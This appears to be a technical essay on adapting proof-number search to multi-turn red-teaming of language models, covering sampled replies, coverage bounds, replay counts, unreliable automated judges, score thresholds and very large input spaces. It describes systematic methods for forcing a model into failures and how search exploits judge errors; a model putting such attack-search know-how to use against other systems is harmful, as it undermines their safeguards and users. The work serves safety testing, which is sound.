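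A tester who runs a private copy of the model can remove most of this variation. One option is 32-bit arithmetic, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say requires roughly twice the memory and computation. Another is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a serving mode of this kind, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. This mode also lets the user fix a seed, the starting value of the random number generator, for each request. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed controls only the random draw of tokens, so the numerical differences need a separate remedy.

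There may also be few enough variations for the search to include them all. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which they take as evidence that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. They describe the differences as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. A tester could therefore run each conversation at several batch sizes and put every distinct reply in the reply set. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the relevant batch sizes would depend on the chip, the software and the length of the text.

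### Several replies at each turn

When an AND node has several replies, its proof number again shows how many of them the tester still has to answer. If the model has two likely replies to one input and eight to another, the inputs start with proof numbers of 2 and 8, and the program first tries the one where the model's reply is more predictable.

Proof numbers give the search little early guidance unless the number of replies varies between inputs. If a tester samples exactly four replies to every input, all the inputs have the same proof number until some of the replies turn out to be wins or losses. A better method is to collect replies until they account for a chosen share of the probability, say 90 per cent. An input might then need only one reply if the model's answer is predictable, or a dozen if it isn't.

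The proof tree grows quickly with the number of turns. With four possible replies at each of three turns, a proof has to cover up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 endings. It needs up to 21 inputs, with one for the first turn, four for the second and 16 for the third. The full tree is much larger. If the tester can choose from 30 inputs each turn, it has (30 × 4)³ = 1,728,000 endings.

Such a proof tree is an adaptive strategy, and reducing it to a fixed script would lose most of its value. Suppose that each of the four replies has a probability of 22.5 per cent, for a total of 90 per cent. A script taken from one path through the tree is sure to work only if the first two replies match that path and the third is any of the four. This has probability 0.225 × 0.225 × 0.9, or less than 5 per cent. The script may also succeed in other cases, but the proof does not show that it will. If the model gives a single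 greedy reply at each turn, the strategy and the script are the same.

### How often the strategy must win

The proof covers only the replies in the reply set, but it gives a minimum win rate against the model's full range of replies. Let c be the smallest total probability of the reply set at any AND node in the proof tree. Each of the model's replies is in the set with a probability of at least c, given that all its earlier replies were. Over n turns, the strategy therefore wins at least cⁿ of the time. With 90 per cent coverage and three turns, this is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

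This calculation does not assume that the replies are independent, because each probability is conditional on the conversation so far. The real win rate may be higher, since the tester might also win after some of the replies the search left out. But the bound falls quickly as conversations get longer. Over ten turns, covering 90 per cent of the reply probability at each turn guarantees a win rate of only 35 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent over three turns, the reply set has to cover about 98.3 per cent of the probability at each turn.

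This is practical when the tested model has few possible actions, as with Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service agent, which chooses between four. Its three most likely actions have a combined probability of 98.1 per cent. If the same probabilities applied at each of three turns, a strategy that beat those three actions would win at least 94 per cent of the time. A language model playing chess would also suit the method, since it has a limited number of legal moves.

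Free text is much harder. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the exact answer has a probability of about one in 38,000, so no handful of answers can account for 90 per cent of the probability. The tester could group similar answers, for example by treating all refusals as one reply. However, the proof would then depend on the same next input working after every refusal, when the search had tried it after only a few. The assumption may be reasonable, but the result would no longer strictly be a proof.

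The probabilities also depend on the machine. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several graphics chips and batch sizes. Those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent in one run and 46.64 per cent in another, where "have" was more likely. The differences are too small to matter much for a bound of 73 per cent, but a tester who relies on 98.3 per cent coverage should leave a margin.

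### AND nodes and chance nodes

An AND node treats a reply with a 1 per cent probability the same as one with a 60 per cent probability. If the tester can beat every reply except the rare one, the node still counts as a loss for the tester. This result would badly mislead a tester who wants to know how often the model fails.

Gao (2021), in *On AO∗, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search*, contrasts this reading with another, in which the node is a random event whose value is the average of its children's values, weighted by their probabilities. Game programmers call this a chance node and use it for dice rolls and hidden pieces. In the rare-reply example, the chance node would have a value of 0.99.

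A chance node gives a more useful number but takes more work to evaluate. Hsu explains in *Chance Node Searching* that good outcomes may balance a very bad one, so the program cannot stop at the first lost reply. It can only narrow the range of possible values by assuming first the worst and then the best for every unexamined outcome. Suppose the tester has beaten replies that carry 70 per cent of the probability, lost to replies that carry 20 per cent and not examined the rest. The win rate is then between 70 and 80 per cent. The coverage bound is the lower end of this range, applied at each turn.

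The tester could turn the average back into a yes-or-no question by asking whether an input wins at least 90 per cent of the time. For a single turn, the proof number would then be the smallest number of open leaves in any group of replies whose combined probability is at least 90 per cent. Finding that group is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by both weight and value, so the simple sum at an AND node would no longer be enough. Several turns would complicate the calculation further, because the values below each node are also probabilities.

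Proof-number search seems to have been little used in games of chance. Even probability-based proof-number search, which van den Herik and colleagues described in 2019, deals with games without chance. Its probabilities are estimates, made from random playouts, of how likely the program is to prove each node, and the opponent's replies still form AND nodes.

### Several versions of a model

A tester may want one strategy that works on several versions of a model, for instance because a company is about to replace one with another. If each version is deterministic, this takes much less computation than allowing for random replies. The version does not change during a conversation, so each one follows a single path through the strategy. With four versions, the proof tree has at most four endings, however long the conversation runs. Treating every version's reply as possible at every turn would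 give up to 64 endings after three turns, most of which could never occur.

The tester may not know which version is answering, so the strategy has to send two versions the same inputs as long as they have given the same replies. The game therefore involves hidden information, and researchers have already adapted proof-number search to such games.

In *screen shogi*, neither player can see the other's pieces. Sakuta and Iida, in *Solving Problems with Uncertainty*, studied checkmate problems in which the attacker knows the starting position but not the defender's later moves. A referee announces captures and illegal moves, and the attacker has to work out the rest. Their program combines all the positions that fit the announcements so far into a single node, which they call a metaposition. A new announcement splits the node into parts, and the attacker must be able to win in every part. The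 result is still an and–or tree, although the two kinds of node no longer strictly alternate. The largest metaposition in their tests contained 1,112 positions.

That program searched one level deeper at a time, and Sakuta and Iida suggested trying proof-number search next. In *AND/OR-tree Search for Solving Problems with Uncertainty* (2002), they adapted PDS, the predecessor of df-pn, to these trees. Sakuta reports that one of the resulting programs solved every problem they gave it, though they still had no efficient way to find the best solution to hard problems.

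The same construction works for model versions. A node contains all the versions that could have produced the conversation so far, and they are split into separate groups when their replies differ. In *Efficient Belief-State AND-OR Search, with Application to Kriegspiel*, Russell and Wolfe (2005) studied Kriegspiel, a form of chess with hidden pieces, and built up a solution by examining the possible positions one by one instead of all together. This made the search at least a hundred times faster on hard problems. A tester could similarly save model calls by looking for a line that defeats one version and trying it on the others only when it works.

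The tester can handle random sampling with fixed seeds in the same way, because a model with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic is deterministic. Ten seeds then amount to ten versions of the model. A strategy that beats all ten may still fail against an eleventh, so the tester has to check it on new seeds.

### Replaying the strategy

The tester should check the strategy in new conversations. The replies from the search are not a fair sample, because the program chose its inputs to beat those replies. The tester should fix the strategy before these conversations begin, then follow the proof tree in each one. The tester should also decide beforehand what happens when the model gives a reply that is not in the tree. The strictest rule is to count this as a loss for the tester. If the tester instead continues from the most similar reply in the tree, that rule becomes part of the strategy.

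Suppose that the strategy wins 59 replays out of 59. If its true win rate were only 95 per cent, the probability of such a run would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The result therefore supports a win rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Other rates require different numbers of replays:

| Win rate to support, with 95% confidence | Replays needed if the strategy wins them all |
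|---|---|
| 73% | 10 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The tester has to choose the number of replays in advance, because stopping after a lucky run would make the strategy look better than it is. A strategy that loses once can still be useful, but a tester who allows for one loss needs 93 replays to support the same 95 per cent.

Replays test the whole strategy at once, so they do not require knowing the reply probabilities. This makes them the more practical check for free text, where the coverage bound is hard to apply. They assume that the conversations are independent and resemble the ones the claim is about. Fifty-nine replays in one quiet hour may all run in small batches and miss replies that a busy server would produce, so it is better to spread them out over time. If the model is strictly deterministic, all 59 replays would be identical, so one is enough.

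### The access a tester needs

The search jumps between branches, so the tester must be able to restart from any earlier point. With a board-game program, this means setting up a position. With a chat model, the tester can usually resend the earlier conversation, including the model's replies, followed by a new input. An agent that changes files or sends messages is harder to restart, because the tester must also restore its environment.

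Restarting can itself introduce small differences. A model writes its answer one token at a time but processes many tokens together when it receives an old conversation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty note that the two kinds of processing use different computations, although the 99.9th percentile of rounding differences was the same for both in their test. A reply after a restart could therefore occasionally differ from the reply in an uninterrupted conversation, which is another reason to run the replays from beginning to end.

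Each input requires at least one model call. With greedy decoding and 30 inputs per turn, every expansion takes 30 calls, plus the judge's time. Sampling multiplies the number of calls by the number of replies drawn for each input, which is usually larger than the number of different replies found. The tester does not need the model's weights, but calculating the coverage bound exactly requires token probabilities, which some hosted services do not provide. If the provider replaces the model during a search, the tester has to collect the replies again, because the stored ones no longer describe the system under test.

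## The need for a yes-or-no goal

Proof-number search needs every finished conversation to be either a win or a loss for the tester. If endings had scores from 0 to 10, an input that guarantees a 6 would not settle an OR node, because another input might guarantee a 7. The proof numbers would also lose their meaning, because a leaf that scores 6 is neither a win nor a loss until someone decides what score counts as a win.

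### Draws

Kishimoto and colleagues describe the usual way to handle draws, which is to search twice. The first search counts draws as losses. If it ends in a proof, the tester can force a win and no second search is needed. If it ends in a disproof, a second search counts draws as wins. A proof then means that the tester can force a draw but no more, and a disproof means that the opponent can force a win. The second search can reuse the wins proved in the first, since they are still wins, but it has to recheck the disproved positions because each could be a draw or a loss.

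A proof often doesn't need the exact result of every position. For 11 of the 19 openings in the checkers proof, *Checkers Is Solved* reports only that Black cannot win. Whether Black would draw or lose didn't matter, because Black has another first move that leads to a draw.

Tests of a model can also end in a draw, for example when the judge can't classify an answer. If the tester counts draws as losses for the attacker, a proof contains only definite failures. If the tester counts them as wins for the attacker, a disproof shows that the model can avoid even the doubtful cases. A tester who wants both guarantees has to run the search twice, once under each rule.

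### Scores and thresholds

A threshold turns any score into a yes-or-no goal, such as "the tester can force a score of at least 5". With 11 possible scores, from 0 to 10, a binary search finds the highest score the tester can force in at most four searches. If that score is 7, proving "at least 5" leaves 5 to 10, disproving "at least 8" leaves 5 to 7, proving "at least 6" leaves 6 and 7, and proving "at least 7" leaves only 7. For m outcomes, Saffidine and Cazenave (2012), in *Multiple-Outcome Proof Number Search*, put the number of searches at about log₂ m. If the tester already suspects a value, two searches are enough to confirm it, one to prove that value and one to disprove the next value up.

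Some thresholds take much more work to test than others. Saffidine and Cazenave give the example of a position in Woodpush, a game in which players slide and push pieces along a row of squares. The best score the first player can force from this position is 2. The largest search was for "at least 3", just above the true value, and it created 178,841 nodes, compared with 84,545 for "at least 2".

Separate searches also repeat a lot of work. Iterative Proof-Number Search, which Carsten Moldenhauer described in 2009, reduces this by storing a lower and an upper bound for each position. If earlier searches have shown that a position is worth between 3 and 6, it counts as a win for any threshold up to 3 and as a loss for any threshold above 6. The program has to search it again only for thresholds of 4, 5 and 6. (Score-bounded Monte Carlo tree search uses bounds of the same kind.)

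Multiple-Outcome Proof-Number Search handles all the outcomes in a single tree. It gives each node n two numbers for every outcome o, so with m outcomes each node has 2m numbers. G(n, o) is an estimate of the number of expansions needed to prove that n is worth at least o to the tester, and S(n, o) is the same estimate for proving that n is worth at most o. G follows the rules for proof numbers, with a minimum at OR nodes and a sum at AND nodes, and S follows the rules for disproof numbers.

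Suppose that a failure can score 0, 1 or 2, and that the model has two possible replies to an input. The first ends the conversation with a score of 1, and the second is still open:

| To prove about the AND node | First reply | Second reply | AND node |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 (G) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| at least 2 (G) | ∞ | 1 | ∞ + 1 = ∞ |
| at most 1 (S) | 0 | 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| at most 0 (S) | ∞ | 1 | min(∞, 1) = 1 |

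One finished reply has already ruled out a score of 2, and whether the score is 0 or 1 depends on the open reply. A series of threshold searches might have to establish this twice.

To choose the next leaf, the program picks the outcome with the smallest G + S among those the tester has not yet secured at the root. It then moves down the tree. At each OR node it takes the child with the smallest G for that outcome, and at each AND node it takes the child with the smallest S for the next lower outcome. If there are only two outcomes, it builds the same tree as plain proof-number search.

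Saffidine and Cazenave compared the two methods on 625 Connect Four positions on a 5 × 5 board. The new method created 11 per cent fewer nodes but took 24 per cent longer, because it has more numbers to update. The comparison favoured plain search, since they counted only the two runs needed to confirm the right answer. A tester would probably care more about the number of nodes, as each one may require a call to the model. The new method assumes that the outcomes are known in advance and have a fixed order. If a tester is looking for both leaked data and false medical advice, and neither is clearly worse, it makes more sense to run two searches or to count either failure as a win.

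### Goals that no rule decides

No rule determines whether an answer is harmful or misleading, so someone has to decide what counts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), raters scored outputs from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The paper counted a score of 3 or higher as harmful, where a 3 meant that the model gave some relevant information with significant caveats. The raters judged whether the model complied, even when the instructions it gave would not have worked. A tester using this standard could prove that a model complies with a request, but not that its answer is dangerous.

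Even with a clear standard, the judge will make mistakes. It will count some harmless endings as failures (false alarms) and miss some real failures. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and the search reaches 1,000 harmless endings. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996 per cent. If the model has only one reply to each input, a single false alarm proves the root, because the tester can choose the inputs that lead to it.

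The result can be misleading even when the model does sometimes fail. If one ending in 10,000 is a real failure, the judge might catch every failure but also wrongly flag about 1% of harmless endings. It would then flag about 100 harmless endings for each real failure, so the first win the search reports would be false about 99 times in 100.

AND nodes can dampen false alarms, because the judge has to be wrong about every reply. With four replies and independent errors, the chance of this is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. However, the tester has many inputs to choose from at each turn, which works in the opposite direction. The table shows the chance of a false proof for a model that never fails, if the tester has 30 inputs at each turn, the model has two replies to each, and the judge sees only the finished conversation:

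| False-alarm rate | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 7.2% | 15% | 47% |

If the judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of conversations, it would flag over 2,000 of the 216,000 possible three-turn conversations, but these errors would almost never combine to form a proof. Each extra turn makes a false proof less likely when the error rate is below about 3.4 per cent, and more likely when it is above. More replies per input would raise this threshold, and more inputs would lower it.

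*Checkers Is Solved* similarly argues that a computing error in a single position 40 plies from the start is extremely unlikely to change the result. This is reasonable for an isolated error, but a judge's errors are often related.

### Errors that occur together

The replies to one input tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misreads one may misread them all. In the extreme case, a judge with an average false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is always wrong about the replies to one input in a hundred and never wrong about the rest. The chance that it wrongly flags all four replies to an input is then 1 per cent, whereas it would be one in a hundred million if the errors were independent, and the AND node gives no protection. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) proves a related result for panels of judges. If their errors have a common cause, the chance that they all err is at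 least the product of their separate error rates. The same mathematics applies to one judge and several replies.

Proof-number search makes this worse by concentrating on the inputs where the judge errs. If two inputs have four open replies each, both have a proof number of 4. When the judge correctly clears the first reply to one of them, that input becomes a loss and the program moves on. When the judge wrongly flags the reply, the proof number falls to 3 and the program stays with that input for as long as the judge keeps flagging replies.

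Nobody seems to have measured this effect for proof-number search, but it has been measured for simpler kinds of selection. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. When Zhou kept the program the judge rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The judge's mistake here was accepting bad programs rather than condemning good answers, but selection favours either kind of mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that discovered that a judge favoured certain keywords, although nothing in the optimiser's earlier attempts had pointed to them.

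The best evidence on false alarms comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose raters read 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent. This figure is close to the situation of a tester who has just found a win, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out everything that the judge had cleared. The sample also contained unequal numbers of outputs from different attack methods. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these outputs. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful was the least successful after a correction for false alarms. It had worked largely by generating many responses, which gave the judge more chances to be wrong.

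A panel of judges helps less than one would expect from its size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using many examples on which people disagree. Individual error rates ranged from 28 to 36 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 91 per cent of the time. Kohli calculates the effective number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

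Misses cause the opposite problem. If the model fails in all four of its replies and the judge misses 10 per cent of failures, the judge will detect all four only 66 per cent of the time. One miss turns the AND node into a loss, and the search does not return to it. Something similar happens in mathematical problem solving, where programs use a second model, called a verifier, to choose which partial solutions to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that plain repeated sampling eventually did better as the searches grew, because the verifier did not limit which paths the sampling explored.

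### Checking a finished proof

The tester can use a fast judge during the search and a better one at the end. This is practical because the proof tree is small. With four replies at each of three turns, it has at most 64 endings, which a person could read in an afternoon. If the person rejects an ending, the program marks it as a loss, updates the numbers above it and continues the search from there.

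Having a person check each win works well only if false wins are rare. With 30 inputs at each turn and one reply to each, three turns give 27,000 endings, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 270 false wins. If the model never fails, the person has to reject them all before the search can finish. Checking wins also doesn't catch failures that were missed. To check a disproof, the person would have to read one reply to every input at every turn, up to 27,000 endings in all.

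If the second judge is another model, it may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge had made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three other judges repeated 55.8 per cent of these errors, compared with an expected 27.5 per cent if their errors were independent. At that rate, a second check would only reduce a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to about 0.56 per cent. Using a larger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Zhou's experiments, a model trained against its own judgments produced wrong but convincing answers to school mathematics problems, and a judge more than three times its size accepted 77 per cent of them.

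Changing the judge's procedure helped more. When Zhou made the judge write its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and the question has one right answer, so it would not transfer directly to harmful or misleading text. For harmful text, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. A proof that covers several replies already does this, although the evidence is weaker if the judge's errors are related.

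### Accepting likely wins first

The checkers team had a similar problem, because a formal proof took a long time even in positions where one side was obviously winning. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore added "likely win" and "likely loss" to the possible values of a position. Their checkers program, Chinook, scored each position, counting one piece as 100 points. At first, the search treated any score above 125 as a win and any score below −125 as a loss. This produced a heuristic proof, a complete proof tree in which some leaves were only probable wins.

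The team then raised the threshold by 5 points and searched again. Positions with a proven value kept it, and those with scores still beyond the new threshold remained likely wins or losses. The program had to search only the positions that now fell between the two limits. It repeated this until the threshold exceeded the highest possible score and only proven results remained. The early rounds showed which positions mattered, so the program could skip proofs that the final tree would not need. Occasionally a score was wrong and the program had to switch to other moves. Most of the effort went into proving likely results, even where human experts would have considered the game over.

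A tester could raise a threshold on a judge's scores in the same way, first counting every score above 60 out of 100 as a failure, then only those above 80, and finally asking a person about the endings that remain in the proof. This should leave the person far fewer endings to read. But the last step still relies on an opinion, whereas the checkers threshold ended at a true win, which the rules define.

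Raising the threshold also leaves the judge's most confident mistakes in place. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined one judge's 12 most confident errors. Half were false positives to which the judge had given a probability of at least 91 per cent. The three other judges agreed with it in 32 of their 36 verdicts on these cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judge it examined most closely was not reliable at any threshold. On outputs from one model, that judge had between a 48 and 64 per cent chance of scoring a harmful output above a harmless one, depending on the attack.

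### From formal rules to opinions

Goals suit proof-number search better the less they depend on judgment. From best to worst, they rank roughly as follows:

1. A broken formal rule, such as an illegal chess move or a forbidden command from an agent. A short program can check this, and it will be wrong only if it contains a bug.
2. A failed program test. If the test itself is correct, a failure is real, so a proof is reliable. A disproof is weaker because tests cover only some cases. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that wrong programs can pass such tests and that drawing more samples doesn't reduce the chance of this.
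3. A wrong answer to a question with a known solution. The main risk is that the checking program fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.
4. A factual question about a text, such as whether a cited source supports a claim. Someone can look up the answer, but a model judge needs testing on the exact question. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims, and no judge was best at both.
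5. A yes-or-no opinion, such as whether an answer is harmful. The tester should have people read every ending in the proof and should not rely on a disproof.
6. A graded opinion, such as how misleading an answer is on a scale from 0 to 100. This has all the problems of a yes-or-no opinion, and the result also depends on the threshold.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a graded score may reveal little about individual answers. A judge's scores for answers to 5,000 prompts correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scored of four answers achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. With scores this coarse, moving the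 threshold by one point could turn a large group of leaves from wins into losses. Landesberg got much better results by asking the judge which of two answers was better, but the worse of two answers is not necessarily a failure.

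## Input spaces too large to search in full

Even with a perfect judge, a tester would have far too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of just ten tokens. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10¹⁷² positions. Possible messages of 35 tokens, the length of a longish sentence, outnumber these positions.

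A language model's context window limits how much text it can process at once, so the game tree is finite. But with a limit of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has half a million digits. Even if gibberish were ruled out and only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10³⁵ messages of 35 tokens.

### Too many branches to list

Proof-number search expands a position by adding a child for every legal move. If messages are ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the first expansion would have to add 10⁵⁰ children and would never finish. The tester could build the message one token at a time, so that each expansion adds only 100,000 children, but would then make ten choices in a row before the model replies. All ten are OR nodes, so every unfinished message has a proof number of 1, and proof numbers don't help the search choose between tokens.

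A shorter list doesn't help much if all the branches look alike. Suppose the tester has 10,000 inputs at each turn and the model always has four replies. Expanding the first input raises its proof number from 1 to 4. The second input still has a proof number of 1, so the program expands it next, then the third, and so on, collecting 40,000 replies before it looks at the second turn of any conversation. It then returns to the first input and has to expand all 10,000 follow-ups to one of the replies before that input's proof number rises again, from 4 to 7, and the program moves on to the second input. The search has become breadth-first, as it can in Go. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) identifies the search's only two sources of guidance as the number of branches at each node and the values of the leaves. Neither helps if every node has the same number of branches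 and no leaf has a value yet.

### Shorter lists

The simplest remedy is to search only a few inputs at each turn. They could come from a person, from templates, or from a second language model. With 20 inputs and four replies per turn, a three-turn conversation has 512,000 possible endings, which is still a lot but manageable. The program should store the list of inputs at each node so that it finds the same ones when it returns. It should also remove near-duplicates, because 20 versions of the same request add 20 branches to the search but will probably succeed or fail together.

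Automated theorem proving has a similar and–or tree. A prover can try many steps on a goal, and a step may leave several smaller goals that all need a proof. *The Mathematical Game* (2023) tried proof-number search in a prover that uses neural networks and got weaker results than with product propagation, which passes estimated probabilities of success up the tree. Proof-number search did not use the network's estimates of how promising each position was in that test, but using networks to set the initial proof and disproof numbers brought no improvement either. Proof-number search therefore may not be the best way to search even a short list of candidates.

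If the list is still long, the program can count only part of it. Kazuki Yoshizoe's dynamic widening, from 2008, computes proof and disproof numbers from a few of the best children. Suppose the tester has 10,000 inputs after one of the model's replies and 50 after another. The ordinary disproof numbers are 10,000 and 50, even if nearly all of the 10,000 inputs are hopeless. If the program counts only the best five in each case, both disproof numbers are 5. The result is still correct as long as the other inputs remain in the search. When one of the five turns out to be a loss, another replaces it, and the node becomes a loss only when no inputs are left. The program still has to create all the children and needs a way to rank them, so this may work for thousands of inputs but not for 10⁵⁰.

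The model's replies can also inflate proof numbers. If an input has ten replies and eight are differently worded refusals, its proof number is 10, although whatever beats one refusal may well beat the others. Shogi programs have a similar problem when the defender can block a check by dropping any of several pieces in the way. According to Kishimoto and colleagues, many of these programs count only one unproven move from such a group. Counting the refusals this way would reduce the proof number from 10 to 3. The proof would still be strict, because the group adds to the count until the program has beaten all eight refusals. If the tester treated all refusals as the same reply, the proof would no longer be strict.

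Tree simulation, which Kawano introduced in 1996, can reduce the work of checking the remaining refusals. Once the program has proved a win after one refusal, it tries the same inputs after the others and runs a normal search only where they fail. Suppose the tester has 30 inputs, one of which wins immediately after the first refusal. If that input also wins after the other seven refusals, confirming this takes seven trials, whereas seven separate searches could take up to 210. In Lines of Action, a related technique reduced the number of nodes and the solving time by 20 per cent each.

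Threats can shorten the list of replies further. The Go-Moku program relied on moves that White had to answer at once or lose. A more general method, λ-search, finds such moves by letting the opponent pass. If the attacker can win after the pass, the move was a threat, and the program needs to consider only replies that prevent that win. An agent could face a similar threat if it fails when an invoice is still unpaid at midnight, it has time for one more action, and only two of its 40 permitted actions pay the invoice. The tester needs to search only those two, because the agent fails if it takes any of the other 38. Such a threat is hard to create in an ordinary chat, since the model can nearly always refuse or change the subject.

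### What omissions do to the result

The tester wins at an OR node if at least one input wins, so leaving inputs out of the search can only turn a win into a loss. At an AND node the tester has to beat every reply, so leaving out replies can only turn a loss into a win. A better result for the tester at a child never makes the parent worse for the tester, so each effect keeps its direction all the way up to the root.

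| Left out of the search | What a proof shows | What a disproof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tester can force a failure | The model can avoid failing |
| Some inputs | The tester can force a failure | The listed inputs cannot force a failure |
| Some replies | The tester can force a failure if the model gives only the listed replies | The model can avoid failing |
| Some of both | The tester can force a failure if the model gives only the listed replies | The listed inputs cannot force a failure |

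Both kinds of error can occur in the counter game. If the program's search leaves out the opening move of taking one counter, it finds only the losing opening and reports a disproof, although the tester can force a win. If the search includes the opening move of taking two counters but leaves out the model's option of also taking two, it reports a proof whose strategy the model can defeat.

A tester who searches free text always leaves out some possible inputs and some of the model's possible replies. The missing replies limit the proof, but replaying the strategy in new conversations can show how much they matter. The missing inputs don't weaken a proof, because one decisive input is enough. They are a much more serious problem for a disproof. If the generator proposes 20 messages out of 10⁵⁰ and none of them works, the model may be robust or the generator may be bad at finding attacks,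 and the search result doesn't show which. A company that wanted to show its model was safe could get a disproof more easily by using a worse generator.

### Limits on length

Board games usually end by themselves, but a conversation can continue until it fills the context window. The tester can stop every conversation after d turns and count it as a loss for the tester if the model has not failed by then. This cutoff never creates a false win, so a proof remains valid. A disproof shows only that the listed inputs cannot force a failure within d turns, and the model may still fail later.

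Raising the turn limit by one each time finds the shortest win among the allowed inputs. If the search finds no win within two turns but finds one within three, no strategy built from those inputs can guarantee that the model fails sooner. This also helps against a model that gives one fixed reply to each input, because the program tries every short conversation before any longer one instead of exhausting one branch first.

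The extra searches add little work. With 30 inputs and four replies per turn, there are 120 endings after one turn, 14,400 after two and 1,728,000 after three. Searching to one turn and then to two therefore adds less than 1 per cent to the work of a full search to three. However, the program must store the number of turns left with each result. If the tester can win a position with two turns left, the tester can also win it with four, but a position that is lost with two turns left may be a win with four.

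### Positions that repeat

In many games, different orders of moves lead to the same position, which is called a transposition. A program can save a lot of work by recognising such positions and searching each one only once. The tree then becomes a graph in which branches meet, and the usual rules may count the same leaf several times.

*Proof-Set Search* (Müller, 2001) gives the example of an AND node with four children that all lead to the same open position. If the tester can win there, it beats all four replies, so the true proof number is 1. The usual rule adds 1 for each child, which gives 4. The program may then search elsewhere for a long time, even though expanding the shared position might be the fastest or only way to win.

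The error can be much larger. Gao (2021), in *On Computation Complexity of True Proof Number Search*, describes a lattice of AND nodes in which every route from the top ends at the same leaf. The true proof number is 1, but the usual rule gives the number of routes, which is 20 in a lattice with seven layers and 184,756 in one with 21. This overcounting worsens the order in which the program searches positions, but a finished proof or disproof is still correct, because a proven position adds 0 to the sum however often the program counts it.

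Gao proves that computing the true numbers is NP-hard in graphs whose branches can meet, even if they contain no loops, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such graphs unless P = NP. Gao starts from a standard logic problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause, such as "x₁ is false or x₂ is true". The formula becomes a graph whose root is an AND node with one child for each variable and one for each clause. A variable's node has two leaves, "true" and "false", and a clause's node has the leaves that would satisfy it. With n variables, proving the root takes at least n leaves, one for each variable. Exactly n are enough only if those same leaves also satisfy every clause, so computing the true proof number would also solve the logic problem. In Gao's example with three variables and three clauses, the usual rule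 gives 6. The true number is 3, because setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true satisfies all three clauses whatever x₃ is.

Programs therefore use approximations. Müller's method stores sets of leaves instead of numbers, so a shared leaf counts only once. It gets the right answer for the four replies, but it can't always find the smallest set, and Kishimoto and colleagues report that it has not succeeded in practice. Weak proof-number search uses a simpler rule. At an AND node with k children, it takes the largest proof number among them and adds k − 1. If the shared position in Müller's example had a proof number of 10, the usual rule would give 40, this one would give 13, and the true number would be 10.

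Different conversations rarely lead to the same position, because a chat model normally sees everything said so far. Each turn also makes the text longer, so a conversation cannot return to an earlier position. The tester therefore avoids counting a position twice, but also cannot save work by reusing its result. A board-game program can treat five independent moves as leading to one position whatever their order, while a chat model may respond differently to each of the 120 orders. Two conversations can reach the same position if the system drops or summarises old messages to make room for new ones.

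An agent can return its environment to an earlier state, for example by creating a file and then deleting it. The tester can treat identical states as one position if the agent bases each action only on what it currently sees. If the agent also remembers its earlier actions, identical states of the environment are not the same position, and merging them could produce a false proof.

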